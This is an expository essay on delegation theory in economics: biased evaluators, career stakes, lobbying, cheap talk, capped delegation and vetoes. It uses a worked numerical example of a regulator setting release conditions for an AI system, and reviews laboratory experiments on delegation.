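# Delegating Decisions to Biased Evaluators: Career Stakes, Lobbying and the Case of AI Developers

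## The principal, the evaluator and the party with a stake

People who have to make a decision often know less about it than someone they could ask. A legislature sets limits on chemicals it cannot test. A regulator sets the terms on which a company may release an AI system, although measuring the system's risks takes specialists and time. The principal is the party on whose behalf the decision is made, and who can keep it or hand it over. The evaluator is the better-informed agent who advises the principal or decides in its place. Delegation means giving the evaluator the right to decide, fully or within limits. There is nearly always an interested party too, who gains or loses by the decision and tries to influence the evaluator. For an AI system, the interested party is the developer.

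The right decision depends on some fact, such as how risky the system is, which economists call the state. The evaluator has private information because it observes the state and the principal does not. If both wanted the same thing, the principal could safely delegate the decision, but usually their interests differ somewhat. Jia (2026) describes the resulting trade-off in *Random Cap*. A principal who keeps the decision keeps control but wastes what the agent (here, the evaluator) knows, while one who grants full discretion uses that knowledge but is exposed to the agent's bias. Voters face this trade-off with elected officials, who see what spending is needed but may be tempted to overspend.

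Paying an evaluator for good decisions requires a contract that defines good performance in advance and a way to verify it afterwards, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), its background paper to that year's economics prize. The quality of a safety decision often cannot be verified. If a regulator imposes strict conditions and nothing goes wrong, it may never learn whether the conditions prevented harm or there was no harm to prevent. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) assumes that the principal cannot promise payments that depend on results, so the principal has to settle beforehand which of the agent's proposals it will accept.

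### A running example

This example uses invented numbers. A regulator must decide how strict the release conditions for an AI system should be. The strictness is *y*, where 0 means hardly any conditions and 1 means the strictest conditions the regulator thinks could ever be right. The state, *t*, is the right strictness. The regulator considers every value of *t* between 0 and 1 equally likely (*t* is uniform on [0,1]). The evaluator has tested the system and knows *t*.

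The regulator's loss is (*y* − *t*)², the squared distance between the conditions it imposes and the right ones. Small misses therefore do little harm, but the harm grows quickly as misses get larger. A miss of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.01, and a miss of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.09, nine times as much.

The evaluator wants the decision *t* + *b*, where its bias *b* is the gap between the decision it wants and the one the regulator would want if the regulator knew the state. The evaluator is more cautious than the regulator when *b* is positive and more lenient when *b* is negative. The developer wants *t* − *g*, with *g* normally positive because meeting conditions takes money and time. Everybody knows *b* and *g*.

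| Player | Knows *t*? | Wants *y* to be | Loss | Preferred *y* if *t* = 0.6, *b* = 0.1, *g* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator (principal) | No | *t* | (*y* − *t*)² | 0.6 |
| Evaluator | Yes | *t* + *b* | (*y* − *t* − *b*)² | 0.7 |
| Developer (interested party) | Perhaps in part | *t* − *g* | (*y* − *t* + *g*)² | 0.3 |

Suppose first that the regulator asks nobody and picks a number. Its average loss from any fixed *y* is

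(*y* − 1/2)² + 1/12.

The first term is the loss from guessing away from the middle. The second is the variance of *t*, which no guess can remove. So the uninformed regulator does best with *y* = 1/2 and loses 1/12 on average, or 0.083. Imposing the strictest conditions to be on the safe side (*y* = 1) raises the average loss to 1/3, four times as much. An evaluator is worth involving only if the average loss then falls below 0.083, and even a perfect evaluator cannot reduce it by more than that amount.

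This loss function treats a miss on the lax side as exactly as bad as a miss of the same size on the strict side, which many people would dispute for dangerous technology. If a lax miss counts four times as much, the uninformed regulator's best choice rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but the regulator still incurs a loss from not knowing *t*.

The other simplification is to treat "strictness" as a single number, when real release conditions cover testing, access, monitoring and much else. Most of the theory has the same limit. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) notes that the literature since the economist Bengt Holmström's 1977 work has mostly treated both the decision and the state as one-dimensional. With two decisions, the principal gains another form of control. In some cases, it does best to fix their sum and let the agent choose the split.

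### Why the evaluator's decision can differ from the principal's

Now let the regulator hand the decision to the evaluator, and let *t* be 0.6. Three separate things can move *y* away from 0.6.

The first influence on the evaluator is its own preferences. It may worry more than the regulator does about rare disasters, or it may be keener on new technology. This difference is the bias *b*, which would exist even if nobody watched or lobbied the evaluator.

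The evaluator may also have career stakes, meaning an interest in what future employers, clients or peers will infer from its decisions. An evaluator with no bias may still choose 0.7 if it expects people to remember who let a harmful system through but not who held up a harmless one. It may choose 0.5 if it hopes to work for a developer and thinks developers dislike strict evaluators, even if no developer tries to influence it. Such hopes are realistic because staff move between evaluators and the firms they evaluate, a pattern known as the revolving door.

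Lobbying, by contrast, requires the interested party to act. The developer can offer money or a job, criticise the evaluator in public, threaten to sue, or supply information. Most of these change what the evaluator gains or loses by each decision, but information changes what the evaluator believes *t* to be. Suppose the evaluator's own tests are incomplete and the developer hands over selected results that make the system look like a 0.4. An honest, unbiased evaluator who trusts those results will set 0.4.

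These causes can overlap. A job offer, for example, is lobbying that works through the evaluator's career. Distinguishing them is still useful because a remedy for one may do nothing about another. Replacing a biased evaluator with an unbiased one does not change the career stakes, and banning gifts does not prevent misleading test results.

Outsiders also have difficulty telling the causes apart. A regulator who sees only *y* = 0.5 cannot tell whether the system was a 0.5, or was a 0.6 assessed by a lenient, ambitious or lobbied evaluator. A lenient decision is therefore weak evidence of capture, in which an evaluator serves the interested party instead of the principal. The causes can even cancel out. If the evaluator's caution adds 0.1 and the developer's pressure subtracts 0.1, an evaluator who does not share the regulator's preferences still gives it the 0.6 it wanted. This is one reason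 to be careful with the ally principle, the claim that a principal does best by delegating to the agent whose preferences are closest to its own.

*The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler, was an early attempt to measure how much interested parties get from regulation. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks. Railroads had a stake in those limits because they were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of payload if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Stigler compared the states and found looser weight limits where farms had more trucks, where rail hauls were longer (and so less exposed to competition from trucks) and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half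 of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

One would expect that pattern if organised interests shaped the rules. It is weaker evidence of how they did so, and road quality is a public concern as much as a private one. Groll and O'Halloran (2025), in *Delegation and Lobbying*, make a similar complaint about the early work on capture as a whole. They argue that it highlighted how open agencies are to organised interests but contained little on how those interests influence them.

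Stigler also predicted in his article that every industry with enough political power would use the state to keep new firms out. He pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. An established AI developer might likewise welcome conditions stricter than *t* if they weighed more heavily on its rivals. In that case, *g* would be negative and the developer would lobby for more regulation.

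### Commitment and equilibrium

Each player acts with an eye to what the others will do, and two further ideas are needed to keep track of this.

Suppose the regulator announces that the evaluator may set any *y* from 0 to 0.8. Such a list or range of permitted decisions is called a delegation set. The evaluator, with *b* = 0.1, chooses 0.7. The regulator can now work out that *t* must be 0.6, and it will be tempted to overrule the evaluator and impose 0.6 itself. An evaluator who expects this will instead choose something higher or less revealing, and the regulator loses the information. Commitment is the principal's power to prevent this by binding itself in advance to accept whatever the evaluator picks from the permitted range. A statute can bind the principal in this way, and a reputation for not interfering can do so less firmly. Jia assumes that the principal commits before the agent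 acts, as work on delegation commonly does. Anyone applying the results has to ask whether a real principal could keep such a promise after a decision it disliked.

An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing their own plan while the others keep to theirs, and each player's beliefs fit the plans the others actually follow. In communication, or cheap talk, the principal keeps the decision and the evaluator gives advice that can't be verified and doesn't itself affect anyone's payoff. If the regulator took every report at face value, the evaluator would report 0.7 when *t* is 0.6. A regulator who knows this subtracts 0.1 from whatever it hears. But then the evaluator does better to report 0.8, and the regulator does better to subtract 0.2. None of these pairs of plans is an equilibrium, because one side always gains by changing its plan. A biased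 evaluator therefore can't give precise advice in equilibrium, even though both sides would like some information to get through.

### Where the ideas came from

The theory draws on several lines of work that developed separately. Stigler's 1971 article argued that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them and have it run mainly for their own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, though readers have associated the article with the idea ever since. In 1977 Holmström posed the delegation problem of how much freedom to give an agent who knows more than the principal but may want something else. Hajiaghayi and Shin credit him with conditions under which the best delegation set is a single interval, and with the result that the agent should have more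 freedom the closer its preferences are to the principal's. Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that concern for reputation could keep managers honest without incentive pay. Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1982) confirmed this only under narrow assumptions and found that the same concern can distort the risks managers take. *Strategic Information Transmission*, by Sobel and Crawford (1982), introduced the standard model of advice. In its equilibria the better-informed party reveals only which of several ranges the state lies in, so some information gets through, and more can when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

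Research on delegation and research on lobbying developed separately for decades after that. Groll and O'Halloran, who review both, put a legislature, an agency and an industry group into one model with quadratic losses. The group first offers the legislature contributions. The legislature then sets a default policy and limits how far the agency may depart from it. Next, the agency learns the state of the world and proposes a rule, and the group puts effort into weakening that rule before it takes effect. The running example has the same three roles, with the regulator in place of the legislature.

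### The order of the choices

The principal first has to decide whether to keep the decision and ask for advice or to delegate it, and within what limits. Dessein (2002) showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that delegating is better as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. The principal then chooses an evaluator, and in doing so also chooses a bias. Once there is a candidate, the principal can work out which decisions the evaluator's career stakes favor, and then how the interested party might influence the evaluator through payments and job offers, criticism and pressure, or information. The rules on who appoints, pays and checks the evaluator come last, because they have to address whichever of these dangers is real.

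Groll and O'Halloran, however, solve their model from the last move to the first, because the legislature cannot tell how much discretion to grant until it has worked out how lobbying will affect the agency's rule. The research they review also finds that legislatures rarely take back discretion once they have given it, so mistakes at the first step tend to last. In the running example, the evaluator wants 0.7 and the developer wants 0.3, so the regulator should ask what the developer would do to close that gap before it delegates the decision to the evaluator.

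## Deciding whether to hand over the decision, ask for advice or set limits

The regulator can ask the evaluator for advice and keep the decision, hand the decision over outright, or hand it over within limits. Suppose for now that nobody lobbies the evaluator, that it has no career stakes, and that everybody knows it is slightly too cautious, with *b* = 0.1. If the regulator decides alone, its average loss is 0.083, as before. The loss falls to 0.031 if it takes advice, to 0.010 if it hands the decision over outright, and to 0.0087 if it hands the decision over with a cap on strictness. Although taking advice lets the regulator keep control, the loss is about three times as large as when it hands the decision over outright.

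### What a biased adviser can get across

Sobel and Crawford worked out how rough a biased evaluator's advice has to be.

If an evaluator says only "low" or "high", a regulator that takes "low" to mean that *t* is below 0.5 will respond to "low" with 0.25, the middle of that range, and to "high" with 0.75. But an evaluator that has found *t* = 0.45 wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so it says "high". It does the same whenever *t* is above 0.4. The regulator works this out and lowers its two responses to 0.2 and 0.7. That moves the evaluator's switching point down to 0.35. The next correction moves it to 0.325, and it eventually settles at 0.3.

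There the regulator responds with 0.15 or 0.65. An evaluator who finds *t* = 0.3 wants 0.4, which is exactly halfway between them, so it doesn't care which word it uses. Below 0.3 it prefers to say "low" and above 0.3 it prefers to say "high", so neither side gains by changing its plan. For any bias, the split *a* has to satisfy

*a* + *b* = ½ [*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2], which gives *a* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

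The left side is what the evaluator wants at the split, and the right side is the midpoint between the regulator's two responses.

When the regulator knows only that *t* lies in an interval of length *w*, its average loss is *w*²/12. The low interval has length 0.3 and contains *t* 30% of the time, and the high one has length 0.7 and contains *t* 70% of the time. The overall average loss is therefore (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 ≈ 0.031.

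With a smaller bias, more intervals fit. The same indifference condition applies at every split, and it makes each interval 4*b* longer than the one below it. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, explain the pattern: an agent who always wants a larger decision is less credible the larger the decision it recommends. A cautious evaluator can be fairly exact about safe systems, since it has no reason to understate risk, but its warnings all sound alike. For *N* intervals to fit between 0 and 1, the shortest must have positive length, which requires

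2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

The evaluator can therefore distinguish two intervals only if the bias is below 1/4, three only if it is below 1/12 and four only if it is below 1/24. At *b* = 0.1, the evaluator can distinguish only two. Once *b* reaches 1/4, the advice conveys no information, so the regulator gains nothing by asking for it.

The evaluator can write a report of any length, but a regulator who understands its motives can safely conclude only a limited amount from it. This limit hurts the evaluator too. At *b* = 0.1, its average loss is 0.041 when it gives advice, and would be zero if it made the decision itself. It would gladly promise in advance to report *t* exactly, but the regulator could not rely on that promise once the evaluator had seen *t*.

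The same game also has equilibria with fewer intervals, including one in which the regulator ignores everything the evaluator says. The calculations here use the equilibrium with the most intervals. Sobel and Crawford showed that, under further assumptions that the running example meets, both sides would choose this equilibrium over the others if asked before the evaluator learns the state. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof of Sobel and Crawford's existence theorem, but the theorem still holds because they supplied a corrected proof.

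### Why handing over usually beats advice

If the regulator hands over the decision with no limits, the evaluator sets *y* = *t* + 0.1 every time. The regulator's loss is *b*², or 0.010.

Under advice, the regulator's decisions are right on average because it corrects for the bias, but correcting for it means getting less information. If *t* is 1, for example, the regulator hears only "high" and sets 0.65, a miss of 0.35. Under delegation, every decision is too strict by 0.1. Since the loss grows with the square of the miss, a small error every time leads to a smaller average loss than occasional large errors.

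The loss from advice grows relative to the loss from delegation as the bias shrinks. When *b* = 0.01, seven intervals fit, and the loss is 0.0033 from advice and 0.0001 from delegation. For small biases, the loss from advice is roughly *b*/3 and the loss from delegation is *b*², so halving the bias roughly halves the first but quarters the second.

| Bias *b* | Intervals under advice | Loss: advice | Loss: full delegation | Loss: delegation capped at 1 − *b* |
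|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.30 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.50 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

Dessein proved that this ranking holds well beyond the uniform example, as long as the conflict is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the running example, full delegation beats deciding uninformed whenever *b*² is less than 1/12, or *b* is below 0.289. Advice stops being informative at 0.25, so informative advice never beats full delegation. Above 0.289, the regulator should keep the decision if the only alternative is full delegation.

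The words "relative to the principal's uncertainty" matter a good deal in practice. If earlier tests have shown that *t* lies between 0.5 and 0.8, the regulator can choose 0.65 by itself and lose only 0.0075, less than the 0.010 it would lose by handing over to the same evaluator as before. The evaluator is just as biased, but the regulator has less to learn from it. A regulator therefore has more reason to delegate when it faces a new kind of system than when it faces the fifth version of a familiar one.

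All of this assumes that the evaluator already knows *t*. An evaluator that must spend effort to learn *t* may work harder if it gets to decide, and that changes which evaluator the principal should want.

### Setting limits in advance

Under full delegation, the evaluator sets 1.05 when *t* is 0.95, although the regulator thinks that no decision above 1 could ever be right. The regulator loses nothing by forbidding decisions above 1, and it should go further and cap strictness at 1 − *b* = 0.9.

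With that cap, the evaluator gets its way whenever *t* is below 0.8, and the regulator loses 0.01 as before. When *t* is between 0.8 and 1, the evaluator wants more than 0.9 and settles for 0.9. That happens to be the middle of the range, so it is what the regulator would have chosen had it known only that *t* was above 0.8. The average loss is

(1 − 2*b*)*b*² + (2/3)*b*³ = *b*² − (4/3)*b*³ = 0.0087.

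The first term covers the states in which the evaluator chooses freely, and the second covers those in which the cap limits its choice. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the general rule that the cap should equal the decision the principal would choose if it knew only that the agent had hit the cap. The more biased the evaluator, the lower the cap. In the running example, delegating has some value until *b* reaches 1/2. At that point the cap leaves the evaluator only one useful choice, 0.5, so the regulator has in effect decided alone.

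If the evaluator is lenient, with *b* = −0.1, the regulator should instead set a floor of 0.1 and leave the evaluator free to choose above it. A statute does this when it lists minimum conditions for release and lets the evaluator add to them.

At *b* = 0.1 the cap improves on full delegation by only 13%, so a regulator who sets the cap slightly wrong loses little. The cap's value grows with the bias. At *b* = 0.3 full delegation is worse than deciding alone, but delegation with a cap at 0.7 is a good deal better than either.

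A cap also beats advice. Alonso and Matouschek compare the two directly, and the numbers above illustrate their argument. Under advice, the regulator chooses either 0.15 or 0.65. Suppose it instead lets the evaluator choose any decision up to 0.65. For *t* below 0.3, the regulator does slightly worse, with an average loss of 0.010 instead of 0.0075. For *t* between 0.3 and 0.55, its average loss falls from 0.056 to 0.010, because those systems no longer all get the same 0.65 as the more dangerous ones. For higher *t*, nothing changes. The overall loss falls from 0.031 to 0.020, and raising the cap to 0.9 reduces it to 0.0087. The cap helps because the evaluator gets the decisions it wants on the safer systems, so it has no reason to exaggerate about them.

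Caps of this kind are common. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* lists practices that economists have explained this way: spending limits for managers, price ceilings set by regulators and maximum tariffs in trade agreements. Alonso and Matouschek also point to the rule in many firms that lets lower-level managers decide on small investments but leaves large ones to their superiors.

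#### When a single cap is the wrong limit

The bias may change with the state. In their review of results since Holmström's 1977 work, Ball and Gao credit Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano (1991) with solving the case where the state is uniformly distributed and the bias rises or falls steadily with it. An interval of permitted decisions is still best unless the bias varies a lot, in which case the principal should allow just two decisions.

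The best choice also depends on how likely each state is. If dangerous systems are very rare compared with safe ones, a cautious evaluator does most of its harm by restricting safe systems, and the regulator may do better to impose a single decision. Alonso and Matouschek show this for a state that follows an exponential distribution cut off at 1, in which high values become steadily less likely. Capped delegation is best when the bias is smaller than the distribution's scale, which is roughly its standard deviation when the scale is small. If the bias is larger, the principal should decide alone. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) later described the best delegation set more generally and showed that an interval is best when preferences are sufficiently aligned.

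If the evaluator is badly biased, the regulator can also set a single limit across several decisions. Suppose that the evaluator assesses two unrelated systems, that *t* is uniform for each, and that the regulator fixes the total strictness at 1 but lets the evaluator divide it. The evaluator would like both systems to be treated more strictly by *b*, but it can't raise strictness for one without lowering it for the other, so its bias cancels out and it divides the total according to the real difference in risk. The regulator loses 1/24, or 0.042, per system however large *b* is, which is half of what it would lose by deciding alone. By contrast, *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* shows that delegating each decision separately is worthless when *b* is 1/2 or more. The method depends on the evaluator being equally biased about both systems, because an evaluator who favoured one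 developer over the other would divide the total to help that developer.

#### Keeping the promise

A cap works only if the regulator lets the evaluator's decisions below it stand, although overruling each one would gain the regulator *b*² = 0.01. At the cap itself, the regulator has no reason to overrule, since 0.9 is already its own best guess. Alonso and Matouschek model the case where only concern for its reputation restrains the principal, here the regulator. The principal faces a new agent each period, and every agent can see how it treated the earlier ones. If the principal ever overrules an agent, later agents go back to giving rough advice.

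In the running example, the regulator loses 0.031 − 0.0087 = 0.022 per decision if the arrangement falls back to advice. That loss is enough to deter it from overruling the evaluator if it values each future decision at least about 31% as much as the one before. A regulator that sets conditions every month will easily meet this threshold, but one that expects to make a single important decision in its term will not, so its evaluator should expect to be overruled.

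A regulator with weaker commitment can still do better than plain advice by offering a short menu. Suppose evaluators trust it to accept decisions that are stricter than it would like by up to 0.05, half of *b*, but no more. It could then offer 0.12, 0.35 and 0.78. The evaluator would use all three, and the average loss would be 0.018, between the figures for advice and for a cap. Alonso and Matouschek prove that when commitment is too weak for a cap, some menu of this kind is optimal for the principal. Their example is a business school dean who lets a department make either two junior offers or one senior offer, but not three junior ones, even in a year when the junior candidates are better.

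### Keeping a veto

Many principals would like to delegate but keep a veto. Unlike a cap, a veto lets the principal decide after seeing the proposal and use what they learn from it.

Suppose the regulator can reject the evaluator's proposal, and a default of 0.5 then applies. The evaluator finds *t* = 0.55 and would like 0.65. If it proposes 0.65, the regulator infers that *t* is 0.55, sees that the default is closer, and rejects the proposal. The evaluator prefers 0.72 to 0.5, so it proposes 0.72, hoping the regulator will infer that *t* is 0.62. The regulator soon learns to distrust 0.72 as well. Near the default, the evaluator therefore exaggerates and the regulator discounts, which is the same problem that made advice so imprecise.

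For this reason, Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is so extreme that protection from the evaluator's free choice is worth the lost information.

Later work, reviewed by Hu and Lei (2022) in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, has qualified this. Anthony Marino (2007) changed the assumptions about preferences and the likelihood of states and found that a veto could be the better arrangement, because an agent who expects one doesn't propose the worst projects. Tymofiy Mylovanov (2008) let the principal choose the default and showed that a veto can then do as well as the best delegation set. A default that the regulator itself dislikes gives it back some commitment, since it will rarely want to use its veto. A regulator that wants a veto should therefore consider carefully what follows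 a rejection, because if the result is a comfortable compromise, it will reject too often and learn too little.

*Countervailing Conflicts of Interest in Delegation Games* (Chiba and Leong, 2023) studies a different conflict, over whether to do anything at all. In one example, a city government asks an outside adviser whether to build a bridge or a pool. The adviser gains reputation if the project succeeds and pays none of the cost, so it always recommends building one of them. Full delegation is then never the best arrangement, however closely the city and the adviser agree on which project is better. The city should keep at least the power to refuse the project, and whether it should keep the whole decision depends on more than the size of the disagreement.

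### When the principal does not know the bias

The models so far assume that everyone knows the evaluator's bias, *b*. But a new evaluator may have no track record, and outsiders may disagree about whether it is too close to the industry or too hostile to it. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010), in *Communication Breakdown*, added this uncertainty to Crawford and Sobel's model and found that the principal may then prefer advice to delegation.

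For example, suppose the evaluator's bias is 0.3 in size and equally likely to be towards caution or leniency. If the regulator knew the direction, the evaluator's advice would carry no information. Because the regulator doesn't know it, "low" and "high" can both be informative. A cautious evaluator says "high" when *t* is above 0.2, and a lenient one only when *t* is above 0.8. Averaging over the two, the regulator responds to "low" with 0.34 and to "high" with 0.66. It loses 0.058, compared with 0.090 under full delegation and 0.083 if it decided alone.

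Advice improves when the evaluator's bias could go either way, because the regulator then has no reason to correct in one direction. If the regulator knows that the evaluator exaggerates risk, it discounts every warning, and the evaluator responds by exaggerating more. Delegation doesn't improve, because a miss of 0.3 does the same harm whether or not the regulator could have predicted its direction.

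Setting limits still works well in this case. If the regulator lets the evaluator choose anything between 0.3 and 0.7, the cap constrains the cautious type, the floor constrains the lenient type, and the average loss is 0.054. Uncertainty about the direction of the bias is a good reason not to hand over the decision completely, but a weaker reason not to hand it over within limits.

The regulator often knows the direction of an evaluator's bias but not its size. It can then set the cap for the largest bias it considers possible. With a cap of 0.9, the regulator's loss is 0.0025 if the bias turns out to be 0.05 and 0.0003 if the evaluator is unbiased, both far below the 0.0087 it would lose at the largest bias. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) proves a similar result for a principal who doesn't know how likely the various states are. Rules designed for the largest possible bias protect the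 principal against every smaller one, though the best rule in that setting leaves the amount of discretion partly to chance.

### When the answer is yes or no

Many decisions have only two options, such as whether a regulator should approve or refuse a release. There is then little reason to prefer delegation to advice. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) derive this result in *Accept or Reject?* for a project that is either good or bad and an agent who has imperfect evidence about which it is.

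In an invented example of the model, the evaluator gives each system a score between 0 and 1 that equals the probability that the system is sound, and all scores are equally likely. For the regulator, releasing a sound system is worth 1, releasing an unsound one is worth −2, and refusing is worth 0. A regulator who could see the score would approve systems scoring above 2/3. Without seeing it, the regulator would refuse every system, because half of them are unsound.

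The evaluator gets an extra benefit of 1 from every sound system released, so it wants to approve any system that scores above 1/2. If the regulator delegates, the evaluator approves all of these systems. If the regulator keeps the decision and asks for advice, the evaluator recommends the same systems. The regulator expects three quarters of them to be sound, so approving them is worth 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 on average, and it follows the recommendation. Delegating and asking for advice therefore give the same result, worth 0.125 per system considered, compared with 0.167 if the regulator could see the scores.

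If the evaluator's extra benefit rises to 5, the evaluator will approve any system with more than a 1/4 chance of being sound, and only five eighths of those systems are sound. A regulator that delegates the decision loses 0.094 per system. One that only asks for advice ignores the recommendation, refuses every system and loses nothing. For yes-or-no decisions, advice is as good as delegation when the bias is small and better when it is large.

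When the decision is a point on a scale, advice fails because the regulator can fine-tune its response. This tempts the regulator to correct for the bias and the evaluator to exaggerate. When there are only two possible decisions, the regulator can't make a small correction. It can only follow the recommendation or reject it, and following it is often good enough.

Garfagnini and colleagues then give the principal, here the regulator, some evidence of its own, which makes advice strictly better than delegation. The regulator can combine the evaluator's recommendation with what it already knows, whereas an evaluator who takes the decision can only guess at the regulator's evidence from the fact that the regulator delegated. They also consider a rule that requires both to approve a project before it goes ahead. This performs worse than delegation, because an evaluator who knows that its approval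 alone is not enough can approve more freely.

A yes-or-no decision about releasing an AI system favours a regulator keeping the decision and taking advice, whereas a decision about the conditions of release favours delegating within limits. If the regulator can turn one question into the other, doing so also changes which arrangement suits it.

### When the evaluator always wants the same thing

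In the running example, the evaluator agrees with the regulator that riskier systems need stricter conditions, but wants them somewhat stricter than the regulator does. Other agents don't care about the state at all. Hu and Lei mention prosecutors who want a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and financial advisers who recommend whatever pays the highest commission.

Such an agent picks the same decision from any range, so its choice reveals nothing, and no cap or floor can help. Hu and Lei show that a random veto can be useful in this case. In their example, a policy maker can keep the status quo, which is worth 0, or adopt a mild or an aggressive policy. Each new policy is right in one of two equally likely states. Adopting the right one is worth 1 and the wrong one −3. The adviser knows the state, but in both states it values the aggressive policy at 2, the mild one at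 1 and the status quo at 0.

The policy maker promises to accept any proposal for the mild policy, and to toss a coin to decide whether to accept a proposal for the aggressive one. The adviser expects a payoff of 1 from either proposal, so it gains nothing by misleading the policy maker and is willing to propose the policy that fits the state. The policy maker gets 1 in the mild state and an average of 1/2 in the other, or 3/4 overall, and no other arrangement does better.

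This arrangement is clever but hard to carry out. When the adviser proposes the aggressive policy, the policy maker knows it is right but must still reject it half the time, which a public body would struggle to defend. The arrangement also leaves the adviser indifferent about what to propose, so a small gift from someone who prefers the aggressive policy would be enough to upset it. A principal in this position may do better to look for another evaluator.

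### What people do in laboratories

Economists have tested some of these predictions by paying volunteers to play the principal and the evaluator. *Authority and communication in the laboratory* (Lai and Lim, 2012) used two games. In the first, the principal did better by keeping the decision, and principals almost always kept it, while the informed players told them the truth. In the second, the principal should in theory have delegated. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports that the results mostly fitted the predictions, but that many principals declined to delegate in the second game.

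The principal could not set limits in either game. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof added this option in an experiment with 466 participants at the University of Amsterdam. A manager and a worker faced three projects, A, B and C, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three situations, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, A gave the manager 120 points and the worker 10, B gave each of them 80, and C gave the manager 10 and the worker 120. The experimenters varied how often this conflict came up. The manager could ask the worker for a message and then decide, or let the worker choose from whichever projects the manager allowed.

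When conflict comes up 40% of the time, a self-interested worker earns the manager 60 points on average if all three projects are open, 70 if the manager rules out C, and 64 if only A is left. The manager should therefore rule out C. By similar calculations, the manager should allow all three projects when conflict is rarer (25%) and only A when conflict is more frequent (60%).

| | Conflict 25% | Conflict 40% | Conflict 60% |
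|---|---|---|---|
| Projects the manager should allow, in theory | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Projects allowed on average, when managers had to delegate | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Link between situation and message (0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Link between message and manager's choice (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Managers who kept the decision, when free to choose | 63% | 65% | 71% |

Managers tightened limits as conflict became more likely, as the theory predicts, though they still allowed too much when the chance of conflict was 60%. Roughly two thirds kept the decision at every level of conflict, and the differences between levels were not statistically significant. When the experimenters removed the option of setting limits, the share who kept the decision rose to 85% when the chance of conflict was 40% and to 94% when it was 60%. Apparently, many people who will not hand over a decision completely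 will hand it over with limits.

Keeping the decision was reasonable in this game. With conflict at 40%, managers gained significantly more from messages than from delegation, and at the other two levels the difference was not significant. This is consistent with theory, because the worker disagrees with the manager only in some situations, and in one of the possible equilibria advice is better than any form of delegation. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether people set sensible limits, but it provides little evidence about Dessein's ranking, which concerns an evaluator whose known bias is the same in every state.

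Messages carried more information than theory predicted when conflict was frequent. With conflict at 60%, the simplest prediction is that they should carry none. Workers told the truth when both sides wanted the same thing, but when interests conflicted, only 2% to 12% admitted it or declined to give information. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a few trusting managers are enough to keep messages useful, since they give even a calculating worker a reason to tell the truth whenever interests agree.

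Brandts and Cooper (2025) found more honesty in a game where several agents had to coordinate their actions. The group did better than its safe option only when a manager made the decisions and everyone could chat freely, and under those conditions agents rarely lied about what they knew. This is some reason to think that 0.031 overstates what a regulator loses by taking advice, especially from an evaluator it talks to often and mostly agrees with. The reason is weaker when the evaluator wants something different from the regulator in every case, as in the running example. The volunteers in Amsterdam earned about 20 to 26 euros for a session, played anonymously, and had no career that depended on what they reported.

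## Choosing how biased the evaluator should be

Based on the numbers so far, a regulator with several candidates should choose the least biased one, because the regulator's loss under the best cap falls as the bias shrinks. This is the ally principle, which *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) notes holds in Holmström's model.

Those numbers apply to an evaluator that already knows *t*. Usually it has to find out, which takes effort that the regulator cannot easily observe. Stephenson (2011), in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design*, criticizes legal scholars for mostly taking officials' expertise as given and asking only how to get it used well. Arrangements that get information used well may discourage anyone from gathering it, so the ally principle can fail when the evaluator has to gather its own information.

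### An evaluator with more at stake

For example, an evaluator must decide whether to release a system that is safe with probability 0.8. The regulator loses 1 if the evaluator releases an unsafe system or refuses a safe one. A study would reveal whether the system is safe, but would lower the evaluator's payoff by *c*.

A neutral evaluator, which weighs the two errors as the regulator does, can skip the study and release the system. It would then be wrong 20% of the time, so the study is worth 0.2 to it, and it does the study only if *c* is at most 0.2.

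Another evaluator counts a wrongful release double. Without a study it also releases, since refusing would be wrong 80% of the time, but it expects to lose 0.4. It therefore studies whenever *c* is at most 0.4. Once it knows the truth, it releases safe systems and refuses unsafe ones, just as the regulator would. If *c* is 0.3, the regulator expects to lose 0.2 with the neutral evaluator and nothing with the biased one.

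Bias makes an evaluator work harder when it dislikes the decision it would make without a study. An evaluator that counts a wrongful *refusal* double would still release without a study and would still lose only 0.2, so it works no harder than the neutral one. *Advice and Competence* (2025) gives an example of an evaluator that likes the decision it would make without a study. A leader wants an intelligence agency to locate a target, but the head of the agency would rather keep developing intelligence than see a strike, and so may prefer not to look.

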